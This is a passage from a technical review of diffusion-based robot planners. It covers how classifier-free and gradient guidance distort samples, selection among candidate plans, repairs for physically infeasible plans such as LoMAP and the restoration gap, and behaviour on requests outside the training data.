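The two agree when the noise is gone. At $s=1$, the guided score pulls towards the centre with a strength of 0.67 per unit of distance when the correct value is 0.60. A deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, changes $x$ at a rate of minus half the score as $s$ changes. Solving this equation shows that $x$ shrinks in proportion to $(1+s)/\sqrt{2+s}$. Starting from a very large $s$, where the variance of $x$ is about $s$, the final variance is

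$$s \cdot \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2+s}{(1+s)^2} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac12.$$

The samples therefore vary less than they should under the formula. A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step comes closer, with a variance of 7/12, or about 0.58. The gap widens quickly as the weight increases. At $w=5$ the intended variance is 1/3, but the deterministic sampler gives 1/16.

Guidance can also overshoot. If the labelled recordings have a mean of 1 instead of 0, the formula at $w=2$ gives a mean of 1.33, but the deterministic sampler produces samples with a mean of 1.62.

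This helps explain why the weight matters in CFGRL, even though its 0-or-1 label should make all positive weights equivalent. Suppose the recorded actions follow a standard normal distribution and an action's advantage equals its value, so every action above 0 gets the label 1. The ideal policy samples from the upper half of the distribution, whatever the weight. But partway through denoising, a noisy action could still end up on either side of 0. Guidance pushes it upwards in proportion to $w$ until it is almost certain to end up above 0. With a perfect network and a deterministic sampler like CFGRL's, the median action is 0.67 at $w=1$ but about 1.4 at $w=3$.

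In this example a larger action is always better, so the overshoot helps. But it also produces actions that are rarer in the recordings, where the value estimates and the network are less reliable. This may partly explain why performance rises with $w$ and then falls.

### Changing the weight during denoising

The errors come from the noisy levels, so varying the guidance weight as the noise falls can reduce them. In the corridor example with both means at 0, using plain conditioning until the noise variance falls to 2, and $w=2$ from then on, gives exactly the intended variance of 2/3. With the labelled mean at 1, the same schedule gives a mean of 1.23, which is now too low. No single switching point corrects both the mean and the variance.

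Kaplan and Erkent (2026), in *Sum of Costs Diffusion with Dynamic Guidance for Motion Planning*, tested when guidance should start for a robot arm with seven joints. Their planner generates 500 plans in parallel over 256 denoising steps and guides them with the gradient of the sum of twelve collision costs. It then returns the lowest-cost plan that passes a separate collision check. The table gives success rates on 1,800 simulated problems.

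| Guidance active for | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Last 32 steps | 90.88 |
| Last 64 steps | 94.33 |
| Last 128 steps | 95.44 |
| All 256 steps | 96.22 |
| From a point chosen for each problem | 96.88 |

To choose the starting point, the planner estimates the finished version of each plan at every denoising step and computes its collision cost. It turns the costs into shares that sum to 1, with larger shares for cheaper plans, and calculates

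$$U = \frac{1}{\sum_k (\text{share}_k)^2}.$$

$U$ is 500 when all 500 plans have the same cost and 1 when one plan takes the whole share. Guidance begins when a smoothed version of $U$ stops changing. Kaplan and Erkent interpret this as the moment when the plans are clean enough to evaluate but have not yet settled into particular routes.

The rule solved only 12 more problems than guidance from the first step, so most of the benefit came from starting early. Late guidance like that of Ding and colleagues suits single actions better than long plans.

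Evaluating the costs on the estimated finished plan mattered more than the starting rule. When Kaplan and Erkent evaluated them on the noisy plan instead, success fell from 96.88 to 91.44 per cent. All of these figures include the benefit of choosing among 500 plans, and the paper gives no result for choosing among 500 unguided plans.

### Generating many plans and executing one

In sample selection, the planner generates $N$ plans without guidance, a critic predicts the return of each, and the robot starts to execute the plan with the highest predicted return. In the earlier two-corridor example, only a tenth of the unguided plans took the better, right-hand corridor. With 50 plans, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one takes that corridor, and an accurate critic will select such a plan. By comparison, sampling in proportion to the exponential of the return chose the right-hand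 corridor 69 per cent of the time.

Selection also limits how far the behaviour can depart from the recordings. With 50 candidates, the robot cannot choose any kind of plan more than 50 times as often as the unguided model generates it. Gradient guidance has no such limit. But selection rarely finds plans that the model is very unlikely to generate. A plan that appears once in 10,000 samples will be among the 50 candidates only 0.5 per cent of the time.

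A critic can score actions by how typical they are instead of by predicted return. In the kitchen, Pearce and colleagues also generated 100 actions at a time and executed the one in the most crowded region, on the assumption that an isolated action is probably a mistake. With a transformer network, this raised the rate of completing four tasks from 77 to 89 per cent. Running eight extra denoising steps at the lowest noise level instead reached 88 per cent. Choosing the most typical action may reduce variety, since they saw signs that the robot repeated a smaller set of task sequences.

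Lu and colleagues compared planner designs, testing selection by predicted return against both kinds of guidance. They also varied the stride, the number of time steps between one planned state and the next. The table gives each method's average normalised score at its best tested stride.

| Method | Maze2D | AntMaze | Franka Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among 50 plans | 163.6 | 83.2 | 83.8 |
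| Classifier guidance | 127.3 | 71.3 | 62.3 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 93.5 | 57.1 | 88.6 |
| One unguided plan | 58.8 | 68.3 | 64.5 |

Selecting among samples clearly scored highest in both kinds of maze and came second in the kitchen. In AntMaze, classifier-free guidance did worse than no steering. The AntMaze ranking also depends on the stride. When the plans included every time step, classifier guidance scored 66.6 and selection scored 57.8.

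Lu and colleagues tuned both forms of guidance for each task, which should have helped guidance in the comparison with selection. For classifier guidance, they tuned the weight between 0.001 and 10. For classifier-free guidance, they tuned the weight between 1 and 6 and the requested return between 0.5 and 1.5, because always requesting a return of 1 could produce unrealistic or unstable plans. Selection needed no such tuning. However, they had first searched for the best complete planner, which used selection, and then swapped in the other methods, so the planner's remaining settings may suit selection better than guidance.

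They attribute the kitchen result to the recordings, most of which are far from optimal. The maze datasets, by contrast, contain many near-optimal trajectories, so a few dozen samples will usually include a good plan. The chance that 50 samples include a good plan is about 40 per cent if 1 per cent of generated plans are good, but only about 5 per cent if 0.1 per cent are. Guidance can make such rare plans more common.

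Lu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and they base it on only three groups of tasks. For AntMaze, they also left the failed recordings out of the comparison. A second experiment, with a simulated robot hand that opens doors, hammers nails, turns pens and moves balls, gives the hypothesis some support. Selection averaged 69.5, compared with 67.7 for classifier-free guidance, 62.0 for classifier guidance and 60.9 for a single unguided plan. Selection scored higher than classifier-free guidance on the four datasets from expert policies (115.4 against 111.7), but the two were about level on the four that mixed human demonstrations with data from a weaker imitation policy (23.6 and 23.8).

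### How many candidates are too many?

Every extra candidate takes computation, but sampling in parallel keeps the delay down if the network is small and the hardware suits it. Pearce and colleagues' smaller kitchen network took 63 milliseconds to generate one action on a graphics card and 87 milliseconds to generate 100 and pick one. On an ordinary processor, the time rose from 45 to 128 milliseconds. Whole plans contain many more numbers than single actions, so the computation grows faster as candidates are added.

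More candidates also give the critic more chances to overrate a plan. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the critic's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The critic then overestimates the highest-scoring plan by an average of $1.2\sigma$ with 5 candidates, $2.2\sigma$ with 50 and $3.0\sigma$ with 500. Under exponential steering, the average overestimate is $\sigma^2$. Selection among 50 candidates therefore produces a larger overestimate than exponential steering when $\sigma$ is below about 2.2, and a smaller one when $\sigma$ is above it. At $\sigma = 4$, for example, the overestimate is about 9 with selection and 16 with exponential steering.

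*Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reimplemented Lu and colleagues' planner and measured how the number of candidates affects its scores. The table gives average normalised scores.

| Candidates | Locomotion | Franka Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2 | 52.9 | 71.0 | 39.7 |
| 5 | 80.4 | 71.4 | 79.1 | 125.4 |
| 10 | 81.2 | 75.5 | 79.0 | 141.9 |
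| 50 | 83.0 | 74.8 | 79.9 | 158.5 |
| 500 | 83.8 | 67.2 | 75.0 | 164.2 |

Choosing among five candidate plans gave most of the improvement. Increasing the number from 50 to 500 still raised scores in Maze2D but lowered them in the kitchen and AntMaze tasks. On one medium-sized AntMaze dataset, the score fell from 86.4 with five candidates to 62.2 with 500, below the 66.6 for a single random plan.

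The paper attributes such losses to the critic giving falsely high scores to plans unlike the recordings. Its example is the largest Maze2D maze, where the plans selected from 500 or 5,000 candidates were visibly abnormal. Yet the robot's score in that maze did not fall when the number of candidates rose from 50 (197.6) to 500 (201.8). Replanning may have replaced the bad parts before the robot reached them.

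### Learning which noise to start from

The same paper proposes Prior Guidance, which needs to generate only one plan. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise fully determines the finished plan, so some draws of noise lead to better plans than others. Ordinary generation draws the starting noise $z$ from a standard bell curve, $p$. Prior Guidance trains a small network that takes the current state and outputs a new mean and spread for each number in the starting noise. The denoising network does not change.

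The small network learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\psi}\big[V(g(z))\big] - \alpha\, D(p_\psi, p),$$

where $p_\psi$ is the learned starting distribution, $g(z)$ is the plan that denoising produces from $z$, $V$ is the critic, and $D$ measures how far $p_\psi$ departs from $p$. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the plans closer to the recorded behaviour.

Measuring that departure on finished plans would be very hard, because a diffusion model doesn't provide a usable formula for the probability of a plan. It is easy to calculate between two bell curves. For example, moving the mean of one number by $m$ standard deviations adds $m^2/2$ to the penalty. The paper proves that the penalty on the noise equals the penalty on the plans if every starting array leads to a different plan and every plan has a starting array. In that case, denoising stretches or squeezes both distributions by the same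 factor at each point, so their ratio doesn't change.

Training would still be slow if the gradient had to pass through every denoising step. A second network avoids this by learning to predict the critic's score directly from the starting noise. Its predictions are imperfect, but using them barely lowered performance. The average scores on the four groups of tasks added up to 413.9 with the second network and 415.0 without it.

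Prior Guidance averaged 84.6 on locomotion, 81.3 in the kitchen, 83.4 in AntMaze and 164.6 in Maze2D. It beat the reimplemented planner with 50 candidates in all four groups, most clearly in the kitchen. But it was about level with the scores Lu and colleagues reported for that planner in both kinds of maze, and slightly behind in the kitchen. Its clearest advantage is therefore that it generates one plan instead of 50.

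However, engineers have another strength, $\alpha$, to tune. The paper tried six values between 0.001 and 50, each of which requires training the small network again. The proof also requires more denoising steps than the planner's 20. A single bell curve can also be too simple. Replacing it with a mixture of several raised the AntMaze score to 85.8 but lowered the locomotion score to 82.4.

### Rewards with several peaks

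A gradient leads uphill from wherever the plan happens to be, which may be towards the wrong peak. Imagine a reward along a corridor with a peak of height 1 at position 1 and a peak of height 5 at position 6:

$$\mathcal{J}(x) = e^{-(x-1)^2/2} + 5\,e^{-(x-6)^2/2}.$$

At position 0, the larger peak contributes less than a millionth of the slope, so a higher guidance weight only pushes the plan harder towards the smaller peak. Selection can find the larger peak if some unguided plans reach it. If one in 20 does, a set of 50 candidates will include at least one such plan 92 per cent of the time.

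*Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) combines guidance with selection among samples for tasks in which the user supplies a new reward function after training. In one test, an agent crossing a maze must also collect gold that lies away from the shortest route. The best guidance weight changes with the gold's location, because reaching gold far from the usual path requires stronger guidance.

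The planner first generates a varied batch of plans. It finds which state variables affect the reward by testing whether the reward's gradient with respect to each one is zero. In a block-stacking task, the block positions affect the reward but the joint angles do not. Gradient guidance moves the block positions towards higher reward, while a second force pushes the joint angles of different plans apart so that the arm movements vary. The planner then branches from these plans by regenerating parts of them with guidance, which takes fewer denoising steps than starting from pure noise.

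Jeon and colleagues report better results than earlier planners on the gold-collecting task, on block stacking with a robot arm, and in an AntMaze with several goals of different priority. The user writes the reward function, so the search does not depend on a learned critic's estimate of return. But if that function measures only where the blocks end up, a plan that moves them through the table can score as well as one the arm could carry out.

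## Why does steering produce physically impossible plans, and what repairs them?

Diffusion planners produce some plans that are obviously infeasible, such as moving blocks through a table, and others whose flaws are harder to spot, such as changing a walking robot's speed faster than its motors allow. Crude steering is one cause, but some infeasible plans appear even without reward steering.

### Leaving the data manifold

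In Lee and Choi's settings, a plan for the largest Maze2D maze has 256 time steps with 6 numbers each, or 1,536 numbers in all. Almost any random choice of those numbers gives nonsense, such as a ball that jumps about the maze. Recorded trajectories occupy only a thin region, called the data manifold, in the space of possible plans. Each noise level has its own region for partly denoised plans, which should look like recorded trajectories plus the right amount of noise for that level.

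A reward gradient can push the plan out of this region, which Lee and Choi call manifold deviation. With a perfect network, the later denoising steps would mostly correct the deviation. Suppose some quantity $x$ is always 0 in the recordings, such as the difference between a planned position and the position that physics predicts. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the correct score of $x$ is $-x/0.01$. If guidance pushes $x$ to 0.5, the score is $-50$, which pulls $x$ back toward 0, and enough further steps would bring it there.

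A real network learns the score from noisy recordings. Only about one in 1.7 million of them would be 0.5 or more from zero at this noise level, so the network has to extrapolate there. If its estimated score is too weak or points in the wrong direction, the next denoising step starts from a plan that is still off the manifold, and the errors accumulate. Park, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe this process in *Temporal Alignment Guidance*. They report that an obvious remedy, taking extra steps that follow the score at the same noise level, is often ineffective under external guidance and sometimes makes samples worse, because those steps depend on the same unreliable score. Even an accurate score can be too weak to help where the probability density is nearly flat.

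Park and colleagues instead train a second network to recognise a sample's noise level, and use the network's gradient to move the sample towards the correct level. When they disturbed image generation slightly, this correction lowered a standard measure of image error from 193.6 to 120.9. With a stronger disturbance, the error fell only from 410.1 to 361.2. Their experiments cover images and molecules, so they are only indirect evidence for the mechanism in robot plans.

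### Walls crossed without a reward

*Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* shows a maze example in which Diffuser was given only a start and a goal, without return guidance, and 5 of its 64 plans were infeasible, with faults such as crossing a wall. The paper attributes these faults to the randomness of sampling, but randomness alone can't put a plan through a wall. The ball never crosses a wall in the training data, and a perfect model would sample only plans like those in the data.

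The network must therefore give some probability to plans that the recordings rule out. A likely reason is that it blurs abrupt changes in the true score. Late in denoising, the score changes abruptly between plans that pass a wall on the left and plans that pass it on the right. A network that smooths out this change can leave a few plans in the middle, going through the wall. Overwriting the start and goal may cause further errors if the network was not trained with clean endpoints.

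Choosing among unguided plans doesn't remove the problem either, because a critic that predicts only return may give a high score to a plan that cuts through a wall. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate check, called SAGE, to sample selection. One network compresses each state into a short list of numbers, and another predicts the next list from the current one and the planned action. SAGE averages the prediction error over the first few transitions of each plan, discards the plans with the largest errors, and subtracts a multiple of the error from the critic's score for each remaining plan.

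In a test of SAGE's check, shuffling the actions in a short stretch of a recorded trajectory, while leaving the states unchanged, made the prediction error jump in that stretch. The SAGE paper reports better results in locomotion, navigation and manipulation. SAGE ignores the later part of each plan, which is reasonable only if the robot replans before reaching it.

### Does the guidance error grow with the size of the plan?

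Lee and Choi nevertheless identify inexact guidance as the primary cause of infeasible plans. Their theoretical argument concerns the guidance gap, the length of the difference between the exact guidance and the gradient of a squared-error return predictor. For any return function $\mathcal{J}$ that is not constant, they state that some noisy plan $\tau^i$ exists with

$$\text{gap}(\tau^i) \;\ge\; \frac{c\,\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}}.$$

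Here $d$ is how many numbers the plan contains, and $c$ is a positive constant independent of $d$. Making a plan four times as long would double the lower bound on its worst error.

The proof rewrites the gap as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}}\,\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\delta\,\epsilon] \big\rVert, \qquad \delta = \frac{e^{\mathcal{J}}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\mathcal{J}}]} - \mathcal{J},$$

where the averages run over the clean plans that could lie behind $\tau^i$, and $\epsilon$ is the noise that separates each of them from it. It then argues that $\delta$ has a positive mean by Jensen's inequality, that $\epsilon$ has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, and that a suitable choice of $\tau^i$ aligns the two.

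This argument fails. The mean of $\delta$ is $1 - \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{J}]$, which is negative whenever the average return exceeds 1, and Jensen's inequality has no bearing on it. The mean is also irrelevant. The proof assumes that $\epsilon$ averages to zero, so a constant added to $\delta$ changes nothing. Only the variation in $\delta$ matters, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its effect:

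$$\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\delta\,\epsilon] \big\rVert \;\le\; \text{standard deviation of } \delta.$$

The noise vector is long because it has many independent components, and a single number $\delta$ cannot correlate strongly with all of them. If returns stay within a fixed range, the standard deviation of $\delta$ has an upper bound that doesn't depend on $d$, so the gap cannot keep growing with $\sqrt{d}$.

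A counterexample shows that the proposition is false under the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the clean plans behind $\tau^i$ follow a Gaussian distribution with fixed covariance. If the return is linear in the plan, $\mathcal{J}(\tau^0) = g \cdot \tau^0$, then $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\mathcal{J}}]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{J}]$ plus a constant. The gap between their gradients is therefore zero for every noisy plan, in any dimension.

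Real plans don't follow a single bell curve, and the gap can grow with $\sqrt{d}$ in some cases. If two routes differ by the same amount at every time step, the distance between them grows with $\sqrt{d}$, and so does the gap at a noisy plan halfway between them. But at a fixed noise level, the noisy versions of two long routes are so far apart that the sampler almost never reaches the halfway point. At higher noise levels, where the two versions still overlap, the gap no longer grows with $\sqrt{d}$. Even a correct bound of this kind would show only that a bad point exists, not that sampling reaches it or that the finished plan crosses a wall.

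### Projecting plans back towards the recordings

Lee and Choi's repair, LoMAP (local manifold approximation and projection), doesn't depend on the proof. It needs no new training, only access to the recordings. After a guided denoising step, it does the following:

1. Estimate the clean plan from the noisy one, using the denoising network.
2. Find the 5, 10 or 20 recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate.
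3. Add noise to these neighbours, up to the current noise level.
4. Use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the noisy neighbours vary, keeping enough of them to account for 99 per cent of the variation.
5. Replace the noisy plan with its projection onto those directions, $UU^\top\tau$, where the columns of $U$ are the directions.

The sampler then overwrites the current state as usual and continues. With 20 neighbours, the projection leaves at most 20 directions out of 1,536, so it removes most errors that no neighbour shares. Some of these errors remain because a flat subspace also contains averages of the neighbours' plans. If some neighbours pass a wall on the left and others on the right, their average can run through the wall.

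As printed, the formula also removes nearly all of the plan's own noise, because the neighbours' noise is independent of it. The resulting plan is cleaner than those the network was trained on at that step. This matters less once little noise remains, which is consistent with Lee and Choi's finding that projection worked best in the middle and late denoising steps. They suggest other reasons, however, including that early estimates of the clean plan favour common features.

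They counted wall crossings in the largest Maze2D maze. The planner was given a start and a goal but no reward, so the test measures how well the repair works but doesn't check their claim about inexact guidance. The table gives the percentage of start-goal pairs that failed.

| Plans per pair | Diffuser | Diffuser with a gradient away from walls | Diffuser with LoMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 49 | 35 |
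| 20 | 62 | 54 | 35 |
| 30 | 66 | 61 | 38 |

By Lee and Choi's description, a pair fails if even one of its plans crosses a wall, so 66 per cent is the share of pairs that failed, not the share of plans. A figure caption refers to the fraction of trajectories, but that fraction should not rise steadily as the planner draws more plans. If every pair carried the same risk, a failure rate of 50 per cent with 10 plans would mean that about 7 per cent of plans crossed a wall, and the failure rate with 30 plans would be 88 per cent. The observed rate was lower, which suggests that crossings are concentrated in difficult pairs.

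The clustering is stronger with LoMAP. The same calculation predicts that 73 per cent of pairs would fail with 30 plans, but 38 per cent did in the test. LoMAP seems to make most pairs fairly reliable while leaving about a third for which nearly every batch contains a bad plan. The method in the middle column helped little, even though it had explicit information about the walls, which Lee and Choi represented as rows of spheres. They suggest that gradient steps work poorly with constraints of such an irregular shape.

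LoMAP also helped in reward-guided locomotion tasks. Lee and Choi compared each planned next state with the one the true physics would produce, and found that LoMAP lowered the squared error on all nine datasets, by 8 to 39 per cent.

In AntMaze, LoMAP raised Diffuser's average score from 13.3 to 34.2. It raised the average for Hierarchical Diffuser, which first plans subgoals 15 time steps apart and then the motion between them, from 55.3 to 86.7. Without LoMAP, the sequence of subgoals often led through walls. The 86.7 average is close to the 83.2 that sample selection achieved with a different planner. These gains show that projection is useful alongside guidance, but the same tests would have to be run with the guidance weight at zero to measure how much guidance contributed to the impossible plans.

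### Adding noise to test a plan

An earlier method uses the diffusion model itself to detect bad plans. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, add noise to a finished plan, let the model remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original:

$$\text{restoration gap}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\lVert \tau - \text{restore}(\tau + \sigma\epsilon)\rVert\big].$$

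A plan that resembles the recordings should come back nearly unchanged, while a plan through a wall should come back as a different route. In the largest maze, wall-crossing plans tended to have larger gaps between the original and returned versions, and plans with larger gaps earned less reward.

Lee and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold separates normal plans from infeasible ones with a small chance of error. However, the proof assumes that the score is much larger in magnitude for every infeasible plan than for any normal one, which is most of what a detector needs. The noise level that worked well in practice was close to the maximum. After so much noise, the restored plan may be little more than a fresh sample. The gap would then measure how common a route is, and a rare but feasible route would have a large gap.

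Computing the gap at every denoising step would be slow, so a trained network predicts it, and the gradient of this prediction is subtracted from the reward gradient. Guidance can exploit errors in the gap predictor just as it exploits errors in a return predictor. A penalty on plans whose predicted gap depends heavily on a few isolated transitions is meant to limit this. In the largest maze, the score rose from 123.5 to 135.4 with the basic method and to 143.9 with the penalty.

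### Letting plans vote

The Trajectory Aggregation Tree changes how the planner uses finished plans, without changing the denoising process. The current state is the root of a tree. Each new plan follows an existing branch while its states are similar enough to those already there, and starts a new branch where it diverges. Each state adds weight to its place in the tree, and states further in the future add less. The robot moves towards the next state with the greatest total weight, and the planner then discards the branches not taken. Plans from earlier time steps stay in the tree and still count towards later choices.

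The paper gives an upper bound on the chance that the tree chooses a bad next state, assuming each plan's next state is bad with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. With 60 plans and $\varepsilon = 0.35$, the bound is about 0.7 per cent. The argument requires $\varepsilon$ to be below 0.5, which may not hold for the most difficult start-goal pairs. Enough of the feasible plans must also take the same route. If 60 of 100 plans are feasible but split evenly between three routes, while the other 40 all take the same shortcut through a wall, the tree follows the shortcut.

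Voting can work with rougher plans, which can save time. On one Hopper task, Diffuser with the tree scored 79.6 using 6 denoising steps per action, starting each time from the previous plan. Ordinary Diffuser scored 74.3 with 20 steps and took three times as long.

The next table compares the three repairs by normalised score. The restoration-gap figures include the penalty.

| Method | Largest Maze2D maze | Maze2D average | Multi2D average | Locomotion average |
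|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 123.0 | 119.5 | 129.4 | 77.5 |
| Restoration-gap guidance | 143.9 | 128.5 | 136.4 | 81.6 |
| Trajectory Aggregation Tree | 133.4 | 126.2 | 136.2 | 81.3 |
| LoMAP | 151.9 | 136.3 | 138.9 | 82.8 |

LoMAP clearly led in the largest and smallest Maze2D mazes, scoring 126.0 in the smallest against the tree's 114.5. In the medium maze, all three repairs scored between 130 and 133. The Diffuser baseline there is also uncertain, since it scored 129.8 instead of 121.5 when Lee and colleagues ran it again. LoMAP scored 131.0, so its improvement could be almost 10 points or little more than 1. Combining repairs can also help, since adding the tree to restoration-gap guidance raised its locomotion average from 81.2 to 84.0.

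### Changing the push itself

Another approach is to alter the guidance so that it does less damage in the first place. Ding and colleagues use a norm-preserving step from image generation in their system for training policies. In $d$ dimensions, the noise that an ordinary denoising step adds to its mean $\mu$ nearly always has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The guided step mixes the noise with the critic's gradient to get a direction $m$, then fixes the length:

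$$x = \mu + \sigma\sqrt{d}\;\frac{m}{\lVert m\rVert}.$$

The sample therefore stays at its usual distance from the mean, however large the gradient is, but the direction of the step may still be unrealistic. Noise is spread across all the numbers in a plan, while a gradient may be concentrated on a few. In the extreme case, the step could move one number in a 1,536-number plan by 39 standard deviations and leave the rest unchanged. The danger is smaller for the single actions that Ding and colleagues generate. For the eight-jointed Ant robot, the limit is 2.8 standard deviations. In their test on that robot, ordinary guidance improved learning and the norm-preserving step improved it further, but they measured reward, not feasibility.

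Ren, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Preserving Guidance*, restrict the direction instead. They measure how strongly the denoised action responds to a small change in the observation, and treat this sensitivity as a sign of how familiar the action is. If $u$ is the task gradient and $g$ is the direction in which sensitivity rises fastest, they use

$$\Delta = u - \frac{u^\top g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g.$$

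This removes the part of the push that would change the sensitivity. For example, if $u = (3, 4)$ and sensitivity depends only on the second number, then $\Delta = (3, 0)$. To save time, the system approximates $g$ using the network's last layer.

In the study's own set of mazes, the method with guidance away from the walls lowered the collision measure from 0.071 to 0.016. Results in a driving simulator were less clear. The projection alone raised the success rate from 49 to 64 per cent but also raised collisions from 0.70 to 0.91 per run. Collisions fell to 0.45 only when the system also averaged several sampled actions, giving more weight to typical and stable ones.

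The formula removes only one direction, so a long plan can still leave the data manifold in many others. Ren and colleagues describe sensitivity as a practical proxy that does not guarantee physical safety.

### The cost of staying close to the recordings

These repairs mostly use similarity to the recordings, or agreement among samples, as a substitute for feasibility. None of them checks a plan against the laws of motion or a map of the walls. Lee and Choi acknowledge that LoMAP's reliance on similarity to the recordings may restrict new behaviour, and they leave to future work tasks that require joining pieces of different recordings. If the recordings run only from A to B and from B to C, every neighbour of a plan from A to C covers only part of the journey, and projection may pull the plan towards one half.

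Some repairs preserve more variety than others. In Lee and Choi's maze plots, restoration-gap guidance removed many wall-crossing plans but drew the rest towards a narrower set of paths, while LoMAP kept a wider range. They also combined LoMAP with guidance towards rare plans, which on its own found uncommon shortcuts but produced more infeasible plans. LoMAP corrected these, but such correction works only for routes similar to recorded ones.

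Diffusion planners still often fail when obstacles are unfamiliar. *GeoSDF-Diff* (2026) compares planners on cluttered maps held out from training. Two earlier diffusion planners found feasible plans 36.7 and 39.8 per cent of the time, and the paper's own geometry-aware planner reached 65.2 per cent. A classical method that searches for a path and then optimises it succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time.

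If the physics is known, a planner can generate only the control commands and compute the states from them. *DFLAT* (2026) notes that every such plan obeys the robot's dynamics by construction, but this approach usually needs many samples. The computed path can still run into a wall.

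## What happens when the request or the situation lies outside the training data?

People often want a robot to do something that its training data doesn't show. They may ask for a higher return than any recorded trajectory earned, or for a route between two places that no single recording connects. The robot may also drift into a state or receive an observation unlike any in the recordings, or someone may rearrange the obstacles, alter the physics or install the planner on a different robot. A planner that handles one of these changes well can handle another badly.

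### Asking for a record return

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, derived an upper bound on how far the reward of generated samples falls short of the requested reward. They fit a reward model to a small set of samples with measured rewards, use it to predict rewards for a much larger set without them, and train a diffusion model that takes the predicted reward as an input. The user then requests a reward of $a$.

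The main theorem needs strong assumptions. Each sample has $D$ numbers but lies in a flat subspace of only $d$ dimensions, as points on a sheet of paper do in a room. Within the subspace, the samples follow a bell curve and the reward is a linear function of position. Leaving the subspace costs reward, much as an impossible plan does. (The paper's definition adds this cost to the reward, but the theorem treats it as a loss.) With high probability,

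$$a - \text{average reward obtained} \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_1 + \mathcal{E}_2 + \mathcal{E}_3.$$

- $\mathcal{E}_1$ comes from errors in the reward model. It is nearly constant for small requests and grows in proportion to $a$ for large ones. Four times as many labelled samples roughly halve it.
- $\mathcal{E}_2$ is the diffusion model's error within the subspace. If the covariance of the data is known, it grows in proportion to $a$ up to about $a = d$, and in proportion to $a^2$ beyond that. It shrinks with the sixth root of the number of unlabelled samples, so halving it takes 64 times as many.
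- $\mathcal{E}_3$ is the reward lost by leaving the subspace. For large requests, the bound on the average distance from the subspace grows in proportion to $a$. The loss then depends on how steeply the reward falls with distance.

With the last error, requesting a higher reward can produce a lower one. For example, suppose the learned subspace is tilted by 5 degrees from the true one, and leaving the true subspace reduces the reward by five times the squared distance from it. The reward for moving $a$ units along the tilted direction is then about $0.996a - 0.038a^2$. This gives 4.0 for a request of 5 and 6.5 for a request of 13, but almost nothing for a request of 26.

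Yuan and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in a simulation with $d = 16$ and $D = 64$. The average reward at first rose almost in proportion to the request, then fell at higher requests. In a second experiment, they steered an image generator with a learned reward. Higher targets kept raising the predicted reward but also widened the gap between predicted and true reward.

$\mathcal{E}_2$ can keep growing slowly well beyond the highest recorded reward. In the simulation, the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, so even a million samples would usually contain none above 5, yet the slower growth continues to about 16, up to a constant that the theorem leaves unstated. Extrapolating this far is possible because a linear reward follows the same rule everywhere. A walking robot's speed doesn't follow such a rule, since leaning further forward may make the robot faster for a while but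 eventually makes it fall over.

There is much less evidence from robot trajectories. Decision Diffuser was tested only with requests for the highest recorded return, so its scores don't measure how it responds to higher ones. Lu and colleagues also tried higher requests, but they tuned the requested return for each task, so their scores don't show how performance changes as the request rises.

### Joining pieces of different recordings

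A new combination of start and goal can be easier to handle, provided that the recordings contain every piece of the journey. Suppose half the recorded trips go from A through X to B, and the other half go from C through X to D. A model that reproduces whole trips exactly gives a trip from A to D a probability of zero. A model that only requires neighbouring pieces to match gives it a probability of

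$$\frac{p(A,X)\;p(X,D)}{p(X)} = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{1} = \frac14,$$

the same as it gives a recorded trip.

Diffuser's V-shaped plans depend on this kind of matching, which its network learns because each time step has a narrow receptive field (the stretch of the plan that can influence it in one denoising step). Janner and colleagues present these plans as an illustration and give no success rate. The illustration also doesn't show whether a real vehicle could follow the plans, because no recording contains a movement like the sharp corner. If the state includes velocity, the pieces have to match in velocity as well as position. This rules out the sharp corner, but it also rules out the new route unless some recording shows a turn.

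In *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* (2025), a transformer that received a new combination of start and goal as direct inputs could not produce a plan for it, whereas a U-Net with inpainting could. The paper argues that direct inputs give every part of the plan access to the start and goal during training, which encourages the network to reproduce whole recordings, while a network with only local information learns to make neighbouring states consistent without favouring any overall route. But the comparison changes the architecture and the conditioning together, so it can't show how much each contributes.

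A narrow receptive field makes long plans harder to generate. If one denoising step relates states up to 4 time steps apart, 20 denoising steps carry information across at most 80 time steps. In a plan of 384 time steps, the start and the goal would have no influence on the middle, and the two halves could follow routes that don't meet. Extra joins also make failure more likely. If each of ten joins independently works 95 per cent of the time, the whole plan works about 60 per cent of the time.

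### Building long plans from short segments

Compositional planners train on short segments and generate several at once to form a long plan. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) introduced one called CompDiffuser, which conditions each segment on its neighbours. An older method, DiffCollage, applies the formula for overlapping pieces to the noisy segments at every denoising step.

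That formula can be exact for clean plans and still wrong for noisy ones. Suppose every recorded plan keeps to one of many parallel lanes, so that three successive positions all equal the same number, drawn from a standard normal distribution. If each position then gets independent noise with variance 1, the noisy first and last positions still have a correlation of 1/3 given the noisy middle position, because both carry information about the lane. The formula sets this correlation to zero, so the two ends of the plan can drift into different lanes early in denoising.

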